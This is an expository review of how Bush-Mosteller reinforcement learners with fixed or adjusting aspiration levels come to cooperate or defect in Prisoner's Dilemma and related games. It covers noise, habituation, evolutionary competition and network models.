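The 2007 result covers any game with two players and two actions. For the three social dilemmas, it shows that a pair of learners converges to mutual cooperation with probability 1 if each player's aspiration level is above the payoff the player could guarantee itself (1 here) and below the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), and if no payoff equals the aspiration level. An aspiration level of 2 meets both conditions, and the result then holds for every learning rate between 0 and 1.

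At l = 0.5, the players are certain to end up cooperating. Whatever their current probability of cooperating, p, the chance that their moves will match in every round from now on is above 1%. An endless run of matches pushes p toward 1, so the players eventually cooperate in every round. If a run ends, they again have at least a 1% chance of starting an endless one. The probability that a hundred runs in a row all end is therefore at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a thousand runs it is below 0.005%, and the probability that every run ends is zero. Slower learning makes the chance of an endless run much smaller than 1% but never reduces it to zero.

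The general proof uses a theory that the psychologist Frank Norman developed in the 1960s for models in which each event brings any two possible states of the learners closer together. The Bush-Mosteller rule has this property as long as no payoff equals the aspiration level. The shrinking gap between two players with different probabilities is an example.

Izquierdo adds that the theorems also apply to a finite population in which two randomly chosen members play each round. If all members have aspiration levels between 1 and 3, the whole population eventually cooperates. Members need not recognise one another or meet the same partner twice in a row, so reciprocity, the usual explanation for cooperation in repeated games, cannot explain it in this model.

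### How long "eventually" is

Even when a limit is guaranteed, learners can take a very long time to approach it. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs from p = 0.5 at several learning rates. At l = 0.5, nearly all the pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around p = 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

Cutting the learning rate eightfold has such a large effect because the pair then needs many more lucky rounds. At l = 0.5, seven matches in a row take the players from 0.37 past 0.9, and the chance of such a run is about one in 28. At l = 1/16, the same climb takes 58 matches in a row, which has a chance of about one in a trillion. Slow learners can also get there with a few mismatches along the way, since each one now lowers p by only a sixteenth of its value. But p falls on average whenever it is above 0.37, so they still need a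 very unlikely sequence of rounds to pass 0.9.

Slow learners also fluctuate much less around the self-correcting equilibrium. The typical fluctuation is proportional to the square root of the learning rate and is only about 0.06 at l = 1/16. A pair would have to drift many times that distance to reach the region where cooperation sustains itself.

Izquierdo and colleagues distinguish three periods, using terms from the economist Ken Binmore and colleagues. In the medium run, the players move toward an equilibrium, and if learning is slow, the average change predicts their path well. The distance they cover depends on the number of rounds multiplied by l, so 400 rounds at l = 1/64 take them about as far as 100 rounds at l = 1/16. In the long run they linger around the self-correcting equilibrium, and in the ultralong run they cooperate. Fast learners go through all three periods so quickly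 that the distinction hardly matters. For slow learners, the long run can outlast any experiment, but the medium run is short, because at l = 1/16 the average distance to the equilibrium halves about every ten rounds.

The model's forecast for people or animals who play a few hundred rounds therefore depends on how fast they learn. At l = 0.5, most pairs should come to cooperate. At l = 1/16, almost none should, and the typical player should cooperate in a little over a third of rounds throughout. The theorem that cooperation is certain is true at both rates, but it is a useful forecast only at l = 0.5.

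### Mistakes

Izquierdo and colleagues also gave each player a small probability, called noise, of doing the opposite of what it intended. The probability p then applies to the intended move, but the player learns from the move it actually made. Any noise makes endless mutual cooperation impossible, because one player will eventually defect by accident.

A single mistake can undo cooperation. Suppose that two players at l = 0.5 are almost certain to cooperate and one defects by mistake. It earns 4, which raises its probability of defecting from almost 0 to 0.5. The other earns 0, which lowers its probability of cooperating from almost 1 to 0.5. From there, the chance that their moves match in every later round is about 3%, even if they make no further mistakes. If their moves ever differ, they fall back toward the self-correcting equilibrium and have to wait for another lucky run.

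Slow learning does not protect the players. At l = 1/16, one accidental defection lowers p only to about 0.94, but the players need far more rounds to recover. These two effects cancel out, so the chance that they never mismatch again is still only about 2%. Once the pair has drifted down to 0.37, slow learners wait enormously longer for the next escape.

Simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues with noise of one in a thousand show both patterns. At l = 0.5, pairs soon reach mutual cooperation, lose it after an accident, and return to it repeatedly. At l = 0.25, they spend longer near 0.37 at first, and after an accident they usually need many rounds to return to mutual cooperation.

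Pairs cooperate less when accidents are more frequent. With noise of one in a thousand, a cooperating pair has an accident about every 500 rounds. If fast learners need about 200 rounds to re-establish cooperation, as the lock-in rate of 0.66 roughly implies, they cooperate around 70% of the time. With noise of one in a hundred, an accident happens every 50 rounds, and the share drops to around 20%. These are rough estimates, but they agree with the simulated pattern at l = 0.5, where average cooperation falls as noise increases.

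Noise hardly affects the self-correcting equilibrium. If m is the chance that the players' moves match, the average change in p is zero where p = m/(2 − m). Without noise, this equation has two solutions, the self-correcting equilibrium at p = 0.37 and full cooperation at p = 1, where the moves always match. With any noise, the moves sometimes differ even at p = 1, so only the lower solution remains. *Expected Motion in 2x2 Symmetric Games Played by Reinforcement Learners* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2008) provides an interactive chart of the average change, in which a user can raise the noise to 0.5. At that level the players act at random and their moves match half the time, so p = 1/3. The most extreme noise possible therefore moves the self-correcting equilibrium only from 0.37 to 0.33.

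When mistakes are rare, pairs near full cooperation still tend to move towards it, because they will probably cooperate in the next round and get closer still. In simulations of a million rounds at l = 0.25, Izquierdo and colleagues found pairs near full cooperation more often when noise was lower. But the players' average level of cooperation depends on how long runs of cooperation last before a mistake ends them, compared with how long the players wait for the next run. It no longer depends on where they started.

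## The aspiration level, fixed or adjusting

Two learners with an aspiration level of 2 end up cooperating because 2 lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. At a much higher level they never settle into cooperation, and at a much lower one they can settle into defection. In some models the aspiration level follows the payoffs a player receives, and results conflict on whether this helps or harms cooperation.

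### The window for cooperation

A player's maximin is the largest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, a defector always gets at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0, so the maximin is 1. In general, the maximin is the larger of P and S, which is P in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt and S in Chicken.

| Aspiration level | Payoffs that satisfy a player | Fixed actions that satisfy both players |
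|---|---|---|
| above 4 | none | none |
| between 3 and 4 | 4 | none |
| between 1 and 3 | 4 and 3 | mutual cooperation |
| between 0 and 1 | 4, 3 and 1 | mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| below 0 | all | any pair, even one player always exploiting the other |

When the aspiration level is above 3, mutual cooperation disappoints both players, so they never stop changing their behaviour. At an aspiration level of 3.5, the average change in the probability of cooperating, p, is zero when p is about 0.43. Each player then earns about 1.86 per round. No run of chance outcomes can lead the players to a more stable state.

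When the aspiration level is between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only self-reinforcing equilibrium, and the theorem described earlier guarantees that the pair eventually reaches it. But the theorem gives little information about how quickly this happens near the ends of that range. At an aspiration level of 2.9, mutual cooperation gives a stimulus of only 0.03, compared with 0.5 at a level of 2. If both players cooperate with probability 0.9 and have a learning rate of 0.5, their chance of cooperating in every round from then on is about one in 150,000 at an aspiration level of 2.9 and 44% at a level of 2.

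When the aspiration level is below the maximin payoff, mutual defection becomes satisfactory in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, with payoffs 4, 3, 0, 1 and an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection is still unsatisfactory, but a player who is exploited in every round earns 1 and has no reason to change.

### When mutual defection is good enough

Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the 4, 3, 1, 0 game with an aspiration level of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5. The largest gap between a payoff and the aspiration level is 3.5, so the payoffs give stimuli of 1, 0.71, 0.14 and −0.14. When both players started at p = 0.9 and made no mistakes, about 70% of pairs converged to mutual cooperation and about 30% to mutual defection. The chance that both players cooperate in every round from this start is about 56%, so most of the pairs that reached mutual cooperation never defected.

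Rare mistakes reverse the result. If one player in a cooperating pair defects by accident, it earns 4, and its p falls from almost 1 to 0.5. Its partner earns 0, only slightly below the aspiration level of 0.5, so the partner's p falls to just 0.93. The pair has about a 15% chance of returning to cooperation immediately and staying there. Otherwise at least one more defection follows, and the pair may drift into mutual defection.

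An accident in a defecting pair has the opposite effect, moving both players closer to permanent defection. The player who cooperates by mistake earns 0 and becomes even less likely to cooperate, while its partner earns 4 for defecting. Each player earns 3 only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which raises p from almost 0 to 0.36. With noise of one in a thousand, this happens in a defecting pair only about once in a million rounds, while a single accident is enough to disturb a cooperating pair.

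Over a long enough period, the favourable start matters less than how rarely pairs leave mutual defection. Simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues indicate that only mutual defection remains common in the long run as mistakes become rarer, even though pairs starting at p = 0.9 usually reach mutual cooperation without mistakes. An outcome that survives in this way is called stochastically stable.

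### Aspirations that follow payoffs

A person used to earning 3 may come to regard 3 as normal. Habituation represents this by moving the aspiration level, A, toward each payoff:

new A = (1 − h)·A + h·payoff

The habituation rate h lies between 0 and 1. At h = 0 the aspiration level is fixed, and at h = 1 it equals the last payoff.

Macy and Flache found that habituation destabilises cooperation and stabilises defection, even though two learners usually earn between 1 and 3 on average, which might be expected to bring their aspirations into the window for cooperation and keep them there. With h = 0.1, ten rounds of mutual cooperation raise an aspiration level of 2 to 2.65, and as it approaches 3, a payoff of 3 gradually stops reinforcing cooperation. Ten rounds of mutual defection lower the level from 2 to 1.35, and as it approaches 1, a payoff of 1 gradually stops discouraging defection.

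A lone deviation also has different effects under mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who is used to 3 and defects on a cooperator earns 4, which raises its aspiration level to 3.1, so the payoff from mutual cooperation would now fall short. A player who is used to 1 and cooperates with a defector earns 0, so it is likely to return to defecting, while its partner has just earned 4 by defecting.

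Habituation can also disrupt learning outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* examines reinforcement learners in coordination games, where players gain by matching their behaviour. The learners learned to coordinate only when their aspirations were neither too low nor too high. With habituation, many learners' aspirations left this range and their behaviour became random.

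### Stronger reactions to the same payoffs

Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, obtained high cooperation with the same habituation formula and the same rule for turning a stimulus into a new probability. They changed the stimulus, replacing Macy and Flache's scaled gap with tanh(β(payoff − A)), the S-shaped function introduced earlier.

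Masuda and Nakamura's players used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and started with p = 0.5 and an aspiration level of 2.25, the average of the four payoffs. When habituation was slow and the sensitivity β was above about 2.7, players came to cooperate in a large share of rounds within 100 rounds. Cooperation remained fairly common even when players made mistakes in 10% of their decisions. Masuda and Nakamura also ran the Macy-Flache formula with the same payoffs for 1,000 rounds without mistakes. Cooperation was much lower, so the payoffs cannot explain the disagreement.

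The next table shows two players who cooperate in every round, with h = 0.3. The older formula has a learning rate just below 1, the fastest it allows, and the tanh formula has β = 3.

| Rounds of mutual cooperation so far | Aspiration level | p, older formula | p, tanh formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.64 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 2.87 | 0.79 | above 0.9999 |
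| no end | 3 | 0.82 | above 0.9999 |

Under both formulas, the stimulus shrinks to zero as the aspiration level approaches 3. Under the older formula, this happens before the players cooperate reliably. When each cooperates with probability p = 0.82, their moves still differ in about 30% of rounds, so the run of mutual cooperation soon ends. Under the tanh formula, the players are already almost certain to cooperate by the time the stimulus disappears.

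Strong reactions also help learners recover from a mistake. An accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes, as with win-stay, lose-shift. This can happen with adjusting aspiration levels at h = 0.3. If both levels are 3 before the mistake, the defector's rises to 3.6 and its partner's falls to 2.1, so the payoff of 1 from mutual defection disappoints both. Their levels then fall to 2.82 and 1.77, so the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation satisfies both.

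This recovery fails if habituation is too fast. After being exploited, the partner has an aspiration level of 3(1 − h), and mutual defection disappoints it only if that level is above 1. When h is above 2/3, the partner is therefore content to keep defecting. If h = 1 and players always repeat a satisfying action and drop a disappointing one, a single mistake starts a repeating four-round cycle in which one player exploits the other, both defect, the roles reverse, and both defect again. Each player averages 1.75 per round. According to Masuda and Nakamura, Posch and colleagues showed mathematically in 1999 that such players rarely cooperate, and that very slow habituation produces cooperation if T is not too large.

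When habituation was slow, with h below about 0.03, the aspiration level moved so little in Masuda and Nakamura's 1,000 rounds that cooperation depended on its starting value. Starting values between 1 and 3 led to cooperation, as they would with a fixed aspiration level, and other values led to little.

Their result therefore does not contradict Macy and Flache's explanation of how habituation weakens cooperation. It applies to players who react so strongly that a single disappointing payoff usually changes their choice. Such players form hardly any habits and behave almost like win-stay, lose-shift players whose aspiration level adjusts.

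### The long run with inertia

Economists obtained more general results for players with inertia, the bias toward repeating the latest action. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998), a player repeats an action if its payoff met the aspiration level, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Payoffs gradually move the aspiration level, and rare random shocks also move it. If these shocks are rare enough and the aspiration level adjusts slowly enough, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma eventually cooperate most of the time.

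The shocks can move a pair out of mutual defection. Suppose both players in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game have an aspiration level of 1, and a shock raises one player's level to 1.5. A payoff of 1 now disappoints that player, and it may try cooperating. It earns 0, but its partner earns 4, which raises the partner's aspiration level slightly above 1. If the first player returns to defection, both earn 1, which is now below both aspiration levels. They may then both switch to cooperation in the same round and earn 3, which satisfies them.

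A second group of results is less favourable to cooperation. In Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, players keep their aspirations fixed through a long block of games and adjust them between blocks, according to the gap between aspiration and average payoff. Players again have a little inertia, but the random shocks affect their inclinations to choose each action instead of their aspirations. In the steady states where players stick to fixed actions, each player gets at least its maximin payoff. The outcome is either Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other, or a protected Nash equilibrium.

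*Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) explains the protected Nash equilibrium, in which a player would lose by changing its action alone and that change could not hurt the other player. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0 while the other rises from 1 to 4. Mutual defection can therefore last, and so can mutual cooperation, because it is efficient. The players' initial aspirations help determine which of the two they reach.

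Their 1998 paper offers another interpretation of slow adjustment, in which each generation of players inherits an aspiration level from the average payoffs of earlier generations and keeps it for life. Two societies with the same game and learning rule could then maintain opposite conventions.

The inherited level must match the payoffs it produces. With an aspiration level of 2, the average payoff at the self-correcting equilibrium is 1.73. If both players then aspired to 1.73, they would be inside the window for cooperation and would eventually cooperate and earn 3, so 1.73 would no longer match their experience. *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) uses a more general version of this argument to rule out most lasting mixtures of cooperation and defection.

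They also found that many of their results required players to keep the same partner. When a player defects on a cooperator, the cooperator becomes more likely to defect, and the resulting mutual defection pushes both back toward cooperation. If players change partners every round, the exploited player becomes more likely to defect against someone else, and the original defector can keep its gain. In Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, a large population changes partners every period and shares an aspiration level based on a population statistic, such as the average payoff. If players respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, some but not all of the population keeps cooperating.

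Initial aspirations matter for artificial agents too. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) presents an algorithm that searches for a suitable target payoff and a behaviour that sustains it. Copies of the algorithm can reach efficient outcomes when they play one another, but this depends partly on their starting aspiration levels.

### A record of past payoffs

A learner with a moving aspiration level carries two numbers between rounds instead of one. The second, the aspiration level, averages its past payoffs, with more weight on recent ones. With h = 0.3, the latest payoff has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the payoff ten rounds before the latest less than 1%. When Masuda and Nakamura matched their learner with partners who followed fixed strategies, its average aspiration level was indistinguishable from its average payoff.

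An adjusting aspiration level is a limited memory of past payoffs. A learner that earned 3 in every round could have a similar level to one that earned 4 and 2 equally often in another game. The level also does not record which action earned which payoff.

The aspiration level does not give a player foresight in a repeated dilemma, because it is the same whether the player is about to cooperate or defect. Foresight requires a separate estimate for each action, since the partner may respond differently to each. The aspiration level does resemble a forecast in that a player that has been earning about 3 could reasonably expect 3 next time. Masuda and Nakamura see a loose connection with temporal-difference learning and with dopamine neurons, which respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

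Suppose a player with an aspiration level of 3 and h = 0.3 defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates. The defection earns 4, so the player becomes more likely to defect and its aspiration level rises to 3.3. In the next round, tit-for-tat copies the defection and the player earns 0. The rule attributes this low payoff to cooperation, the action the player has just taken, and the higher aspiration level makes the shortfall larger.

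## Bush-Mosteller learners in evolutionary models of cooperation

When behaviour spreads through selection or copying, defectors earn more than the cooperators they meet, so cooperation disappears unless something protects it. Some modellers have shown that a Bush-Mosteller learner can follow the same equation as natural selection. Others have had learners compete against fixed strategies, or replaced copying with learning in populations on networks. In these models the rule's advantage over selection and copying comes mostly from disappointment, which can move a player away from defection even when nobody nearby is earning more.

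### When every payoff is a reward

*Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) counts the economist John Cross's work among the roots of aspiration-based learning. In the 1970s, Cross studied a version of the Bush-Mosteller rule in which every payoff is a reward, which corresponds to an aspiration level below the lowest payoff. Every action then becomes more likely after the learner takes it, and a better payoff strengthens it more.

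Let p be the probability of cooperating, and let u_C and u_D be the average stimulus from cooperating and from defecting. The learner cooperates with probability p, and p then rises by l·u_C·(1 − p) on average. It defects with probability 1 − p, and p then falls by l·u_D·p. The expected change in p is therefore

p·l·u_C·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·l·u_D·p = l·p·(1 − p)·(u_C − u_D).

The learner's overall average stimulus is ū = p·u_C + (1 − p)·u_D. Subtracting this from u_C gives u_C − ū = (1 − p)(u_C − u_D), so the expected change is

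l·p·(u_C − ū).

Cross used payoffs between 0 and 1 directly as stimuli, with no separate learning rate. The expected change in p, the probability of choosing an action, is then p times the difference between the action's payoff and the average payoff, which is the replicator equation. In a population, p stands for the share of cooperators. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the equation for populations, where a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff relative to the population average. The result also holds for more than two actions if the actions not chosen lose probability in proportion to their current probabilities.

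In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equation always favours defection. With payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of −1, the stimuli are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Whatever the partner does, defecting gives a stimulus 0.2 higher than cooperating, so the expected change in the probability of cooperating, p, is −0.2·l·p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1.

Individual pairs need not follow the average. If two such learners start at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5, about one pair in twenty cooperates in every round from the first onward, because mutual cooperation is also rewarded and soon becomes a habit. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that the learning process follows the replicator equation more closely as the learning steps get smaller, but only over a limited time.

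The replicator equation depends only on differences between payoffs, so adding two points to every payoff does not change its dynamics. For a Bush-Mosteller learner with a fixed aspiration level of 2, the same change would make mutual defection satisfying instead of disappointing. At the original payoffs, disappointment with mutual defection holds two such learners near p = 0.37, but the replicator equation has no resting point there.

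### Learners against fixed strategies

A learner that cooperates well with its own kind may still lose to other strategies, so Masuda and Nakamura matched their learner with partners that never learn. The learner had a moving aspiration level, with a habituation rate of 0.3, and reacted strongly to each payoff, with a sensitivity of 3. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and both players made mistakes in 2% of their decisions.

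The next table compares its average payoff per round with the payoffs of two fixed strategies, calculated for very rare mistakes.

| Partner | Best possible | Learner | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | above 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | about 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | about 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The moving aspiration level explains the learner's advantage over win-stay, lose-shift in the first two rows. Against an unconditional cooperator, win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a payoff of either 3 or 5, so each mistake switches it between cooperating and defecting, and it spends half its time on each. The learner also begins to defect after a mistake, but its aspiration level then climbs toward 5. A later payoff of 3 is below that level, so the learner goes back to defecting. Against an unconditional defector, its aspiration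 level falls toward 1, so it stops trying to cooperate.

The learner does poorly against tit-for-tat after a mistake. If it defects by mistake while both are cooperating, it earns 5 and defects again. Tit-for-tat now defects too, and the learner earns 1. This disappointing payoff leads it to cooperate, but tit-for-tat defects in response to its last defection, and the learner earns 0. It then defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, and earns 5 again. This cycle of 5, 1 and 0 averages 2 per round and repeats until another mistake interrupts it.

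Any mistake ends mutual cooperation, but only about a third of mistakes during the cycle restore it. The pair therefore spends roughly a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation and cooperates in half of all rounds, which matches the rate Masuda and Nakamura found. A player that never intended to defect would earn almost 3. Still, tit-for-tat does no better against a copy of itself, because one mistake starts a long exchange of retaliation. The learner cooperates much more with generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections.

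Masuda and Nakamura then let strategies compete. Their non-learners had a separate probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each probability could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 256 types, including tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and the two unconditional strategies. The population began with ten non-learners of each type and 25 learners. After everyone had played everyone else, two players were drawn at random and one copied the other. The lower earner was more likely to copy, with a probability of 62% if it had earned half a point less per round.

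The learners began as 1% of the population and eventually took over. They also took over in a run with 1,296 types and two players of each. Their flexibility was especially useful in these mixtures because only 16 of the 256 types respond in a fixed way to every outcome, and defection is often the best reply to a partner that behaves almost at random. These were two typical runs with well-chosen settings for the learners. The runs had no mutations, so they do not test whether an established population of learners could keep out new strategies.

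The learners succeed across a range of settings. Masuda and Nakamura found that two learners needed nearly the same benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation to become near-complete at any habituation rate below about 0.25. When a learner was paired with a partner much less sensitive to payoffs, it cooperated little, but the partner did not exploit it.

### How the ability to learn evolves

Those simulations gave the learners good settings from the start. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011) uses selection to find the settings. Each of 500 players inherited an initial aspiration level and a habituation rate, with small mutations, and played 200 rounds with every other player. Payoffs were 5, 4, 2 and 0. Everyone started with an aspiration level below 0 and a habituation rate of 0, and intended to defect in the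 first round. Such players are satisfied with any payoff, so they keep defecting.

Without habituation, selection raises the aspiration level only to about 2, the payoff for mutual defection. A population just below that level keeps defecting and earns 2 per round. A mutant just above 2 plays win-stay, lose-shift, so it keeps returning to cooperation with partners who earn 5 from it and continue to defect. With rare mistakes, the mutant averages only 1.6. This barrier to higher aspiration levels exists if 3P is larger than R + 2S. The 4, 3, 1, 0 game lies on the boundary, since both sides equal 3, so the need for habituation depends partly on the payoffs that Tanabe and Masuda chose.

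Habituation lets players cross the barrier during their lifetimes, with the help of a mistake. Take two defectors with aspiration levels of 2 and a habituation rate of 0.1, who always drop a disappointing action:

- One player cooperates by mistake. It earns 0, and its aspiration level falls to 1.8. Its partner earns 5, and its level rises to 2.3.
- Both defect and earn 2. This satisfies the first player but disappoints its partner.
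- The partner tries cooperation and earns 0, while the first player earns 5. Their levels are now 2.04 and 2.14.
- Both defect and earn 2, which disappoints both of them.
- Both cooperate and earn 4.

The last step fails if the habituation rate exceeds about 0.18, because exploitation then lowers the partner's aspiration level below 2. The process never begins without mistakes, so mistakes help cooperation here, although they disrupt cooperating pairs whose aspiration levels are fixed.

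In the evolutionary simulations, the average habituation rate passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations, and the average initial aspiration level passed 2 after about 376,000. Only one player copies another in each generation, so 376,000 generations amount to about 750 copying events per member of the population. Players with initial aspiration levels above 2 cooperated almost from the start of each match, and once they appeared, they quickly replaced the rest.

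Tanabe and Masuda interpret this as a Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a population reach a behaviour that evolution later makes innate. When learning reduced players' payoffs, the habituation rate rose at first and then fell, as the usual account of the effect predicts. Cooperation still evolved when a habituation rate of 0.1 reduced a player's payoff by one point per round. But they ran only five simulations for each setting, and when mutations in the aspiration level were smaller, one of the five had not crossed the barrier after two million generations. Mutual cooperation was no longer stable when players made mistakes in 10% of decisions.

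### Learning in place of copying on a network

In many models, each player interacts only with its neighbours in a network. Copying can then sustain cooperation, because cooperators form clusters, earn well from one another and attract imitators at the edges. In theory, this works if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation exceeds the number of neighbours. Players must know what their neighbours earn to copy in this way, but Bush-Mosteller learners do not need that information.

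Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, tested whether such learners also benefit from a fixed network. They placed 100 players on a ring, each with k neighbours. In each round, a player either cooperated with all its neighbours, paying 1 per neighbour to give each a benefit b, or defected against all of them. Its payoff was the average over its neighbours. Players kept their positions in one treatment and were shuffled after every round in the other.

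The players used the tanh formula with a sensitivity of 0.2, a fixed aspiration level of 1 and a mistake rate of 5%. They began with a cooperation probability of 0.8. With two neighbours and b = 6, the fixed network produced more cooperation than the shuffled one over 50 rounds. With b = 2, fixing or shuffling the network made no difference. Laboratory experiments with people had found the same pattern.

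The payoffs help to explain why.

| Neighbours who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff, b = 6 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Defector's payoff, b = 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperator's payoff, b = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defector's payoff, b = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When b = 6, a cooperator between two cooperators earns 5, well above its aspiration level, and its probability of cooperating rises from 0.8 to 0.93. On a fixed ring, the same neighbours share many of these good rounds and can form the habit of cooperating together, much as a pair does. Shuffling separates them before their habits can support one another. When b = 2, even a cooperator between two cooperators earns exactly 1, so cooperation is never reinforced and no habit forms that a fixed network could sustain.

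The aspiration level of 1 is therefore important, but Ezaki and Masuda also tried other levels and varied the mistake rate. With b = 2, the difference between fixed and shuffled networks was small for every combination they tried. With b = 6, fixed networks produced more cooperation in a fairly large range of settings, and the advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew. A payoff averaged over many neighbours depends less on any one of them. Where fixed networks helped, cooperators also tended to have cooperating neighbours, which did not happen in shuffled networks.

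The network helps under a condition similar to the one in imitation theory, but for a different reason. The theory's prediction is about the chance that cooperation eventually takes over a whole population when payoffs only slightly affect behaviour. Ezaki and Masuda's learners reproduce a difference in cooperation within a few dozen rounds, without copying one another. They do this by building habits gradually and reacting much more weakly to payoffs than Masuda and Nakamura's pairs needed to.

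The information used to compute the stimulus also affects cooperation. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, simulated populations with two types of Bush-Mosteller player. Local players responded to their own performance, and global players received their stimuli from the whole neighbourhood. Global players were decisive in sustaining cooperation and formed clusters of cooperators with stronger boundaries, while local players failed to sustain cooperation.

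A simple calculation suggests a reason. If a player's stimulus came from the average payoff of itself and its partner, exploiting a cooperator in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game would yield 2 instead of 4. With an aspiration level of 2, exploitation would no longer be rewarding, while mutual cooperation would still yield 3. But a player who learns this way must know its neighbours' payoffs, so the rule loses much of the advantage it has over copying, which is that players need to observe less.

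Recent models also apply the rule to players' choice of connections. In *Enhancing cooperation in dynamic networks through reinforcement-learning-based rewiring strategies*, players learn both whether to cooperate and which connections to keep. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) uses the rule as a baseline for Q-learning. Zheng and colleagues describe the Bush-Mosteller model as an early form of reinforcement learning and Q-learning as the more influential approach, and most of the recent work they review uses Q-learning.

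### Dissatisfied players who copy

Many evolutionary models use aspiration levels without using the Bush-Mosteller rule. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduced the win-stay-lose-learn rule, in which a satisfied player keeps its strategy and a dissatisfied player considers copying a randomly chosen neighbour. The player uses its own payoff to decide whether to consider copying, but does not learn from its payoffs which action to take.

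The difference is clearest in a population where everyone defects and is dissatisfied. Bush-Mosteller learners become more likely to cooperate because defecting has left them dissatisfied, while win-stay-lose-learn players keep defecting because they have only defectors to copy. A Bush-Mosteller learner can also become gradually more inclined to cooperate, whereas a win-stay-lose-learn player is always either a cooperator or a defector.

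Liu and colleagues placed players on a square grid, each with four neighbours. A cooperator earned 1 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earned b > 1 from each, and all other encounters yielded 0. A cooperator on the straight edge of a large cluster has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector beside it has one and earns b. If the aspiration level lies between b and 3, the cooperator is satisfied and keeps cooperating, while the defector is dissatisfied and may copy its better-off neighbour.

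Cooperation is highest at intermediate aspiration levels, where a few cooperators can sometimes take over the grid. At very low levels everyone is satisfied, so the initial mixture hardly changes. At very high levels nobody is satisfied, and the model becomes ordinary copying. Cooperators then survive only if the temptation to defect is small. Because payoffs on the grid come in steps, the outcome can jump when the aspiration level passes 1, 2 or 3.

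Models with changing aspirations can still rely on copying rather than Bush-Mosteller learning. *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule* (2020) lets each player's aspiration level follow its payoffs, as in habituation, but dissatisfied players still look to their neighbours for a strategy to copy. *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2010) uses "aspire" in a different sense, to describe players who choose their most successful neighbours as models to copy.

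Another family of models is closer to the Bush-Mosteller rule because its players judge their own payoffs and copy nobody. Each player carries a current strategy from round to round, where a Bush-Mosteller learner carries a probability of cooperating, and is more likely to switch the further its payoff falls short of its aspiration. *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate* (Lim and Wittek, 2018) treats this as a special case of reinforcement learning. If payoffs have no influence, a player in that model switches with probability one half whenever it reconsiders, whereas a Bush-Mosteller learner with zero sensitivity never changes its probability of cooperating.

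Lim and Wittek calculate that, when payoffs have a weak influence, the share of cooperators settles at about 1/2 − βρ/8, where β is the sensitivity and ρ the cost of cooperating relative to its benefit. This share is always below half, but copying would drive it to zero in the same well-mixed population. If the rule is changed so that satisfied players defect and dissatisfied players cooperate, cooperators outnumber defectors whenever the aspiration level exceeds (1 − ρ)/2. Players following the changed rule stop cooperating as soon as cooperation succeeds, which is the opposite of what Bush-Mosteller learners do.

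Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) show in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* that the network matters much less when players do not copy one another. When payoffs have a weak influence and a player's aspiration level does not depend on its strategy, cooperation is the more common choice only if R + S is larger than T + P. This condition is the same for every network and every distribution of aspiration levels. No Prisoner's Dilemma can meet it, since T exceeds R and P exceeds S, but cooperation can prevail if players have higher aspirations when they defect. When players copy one another, the corresponding condition depends on the network, the population size and how they copy.

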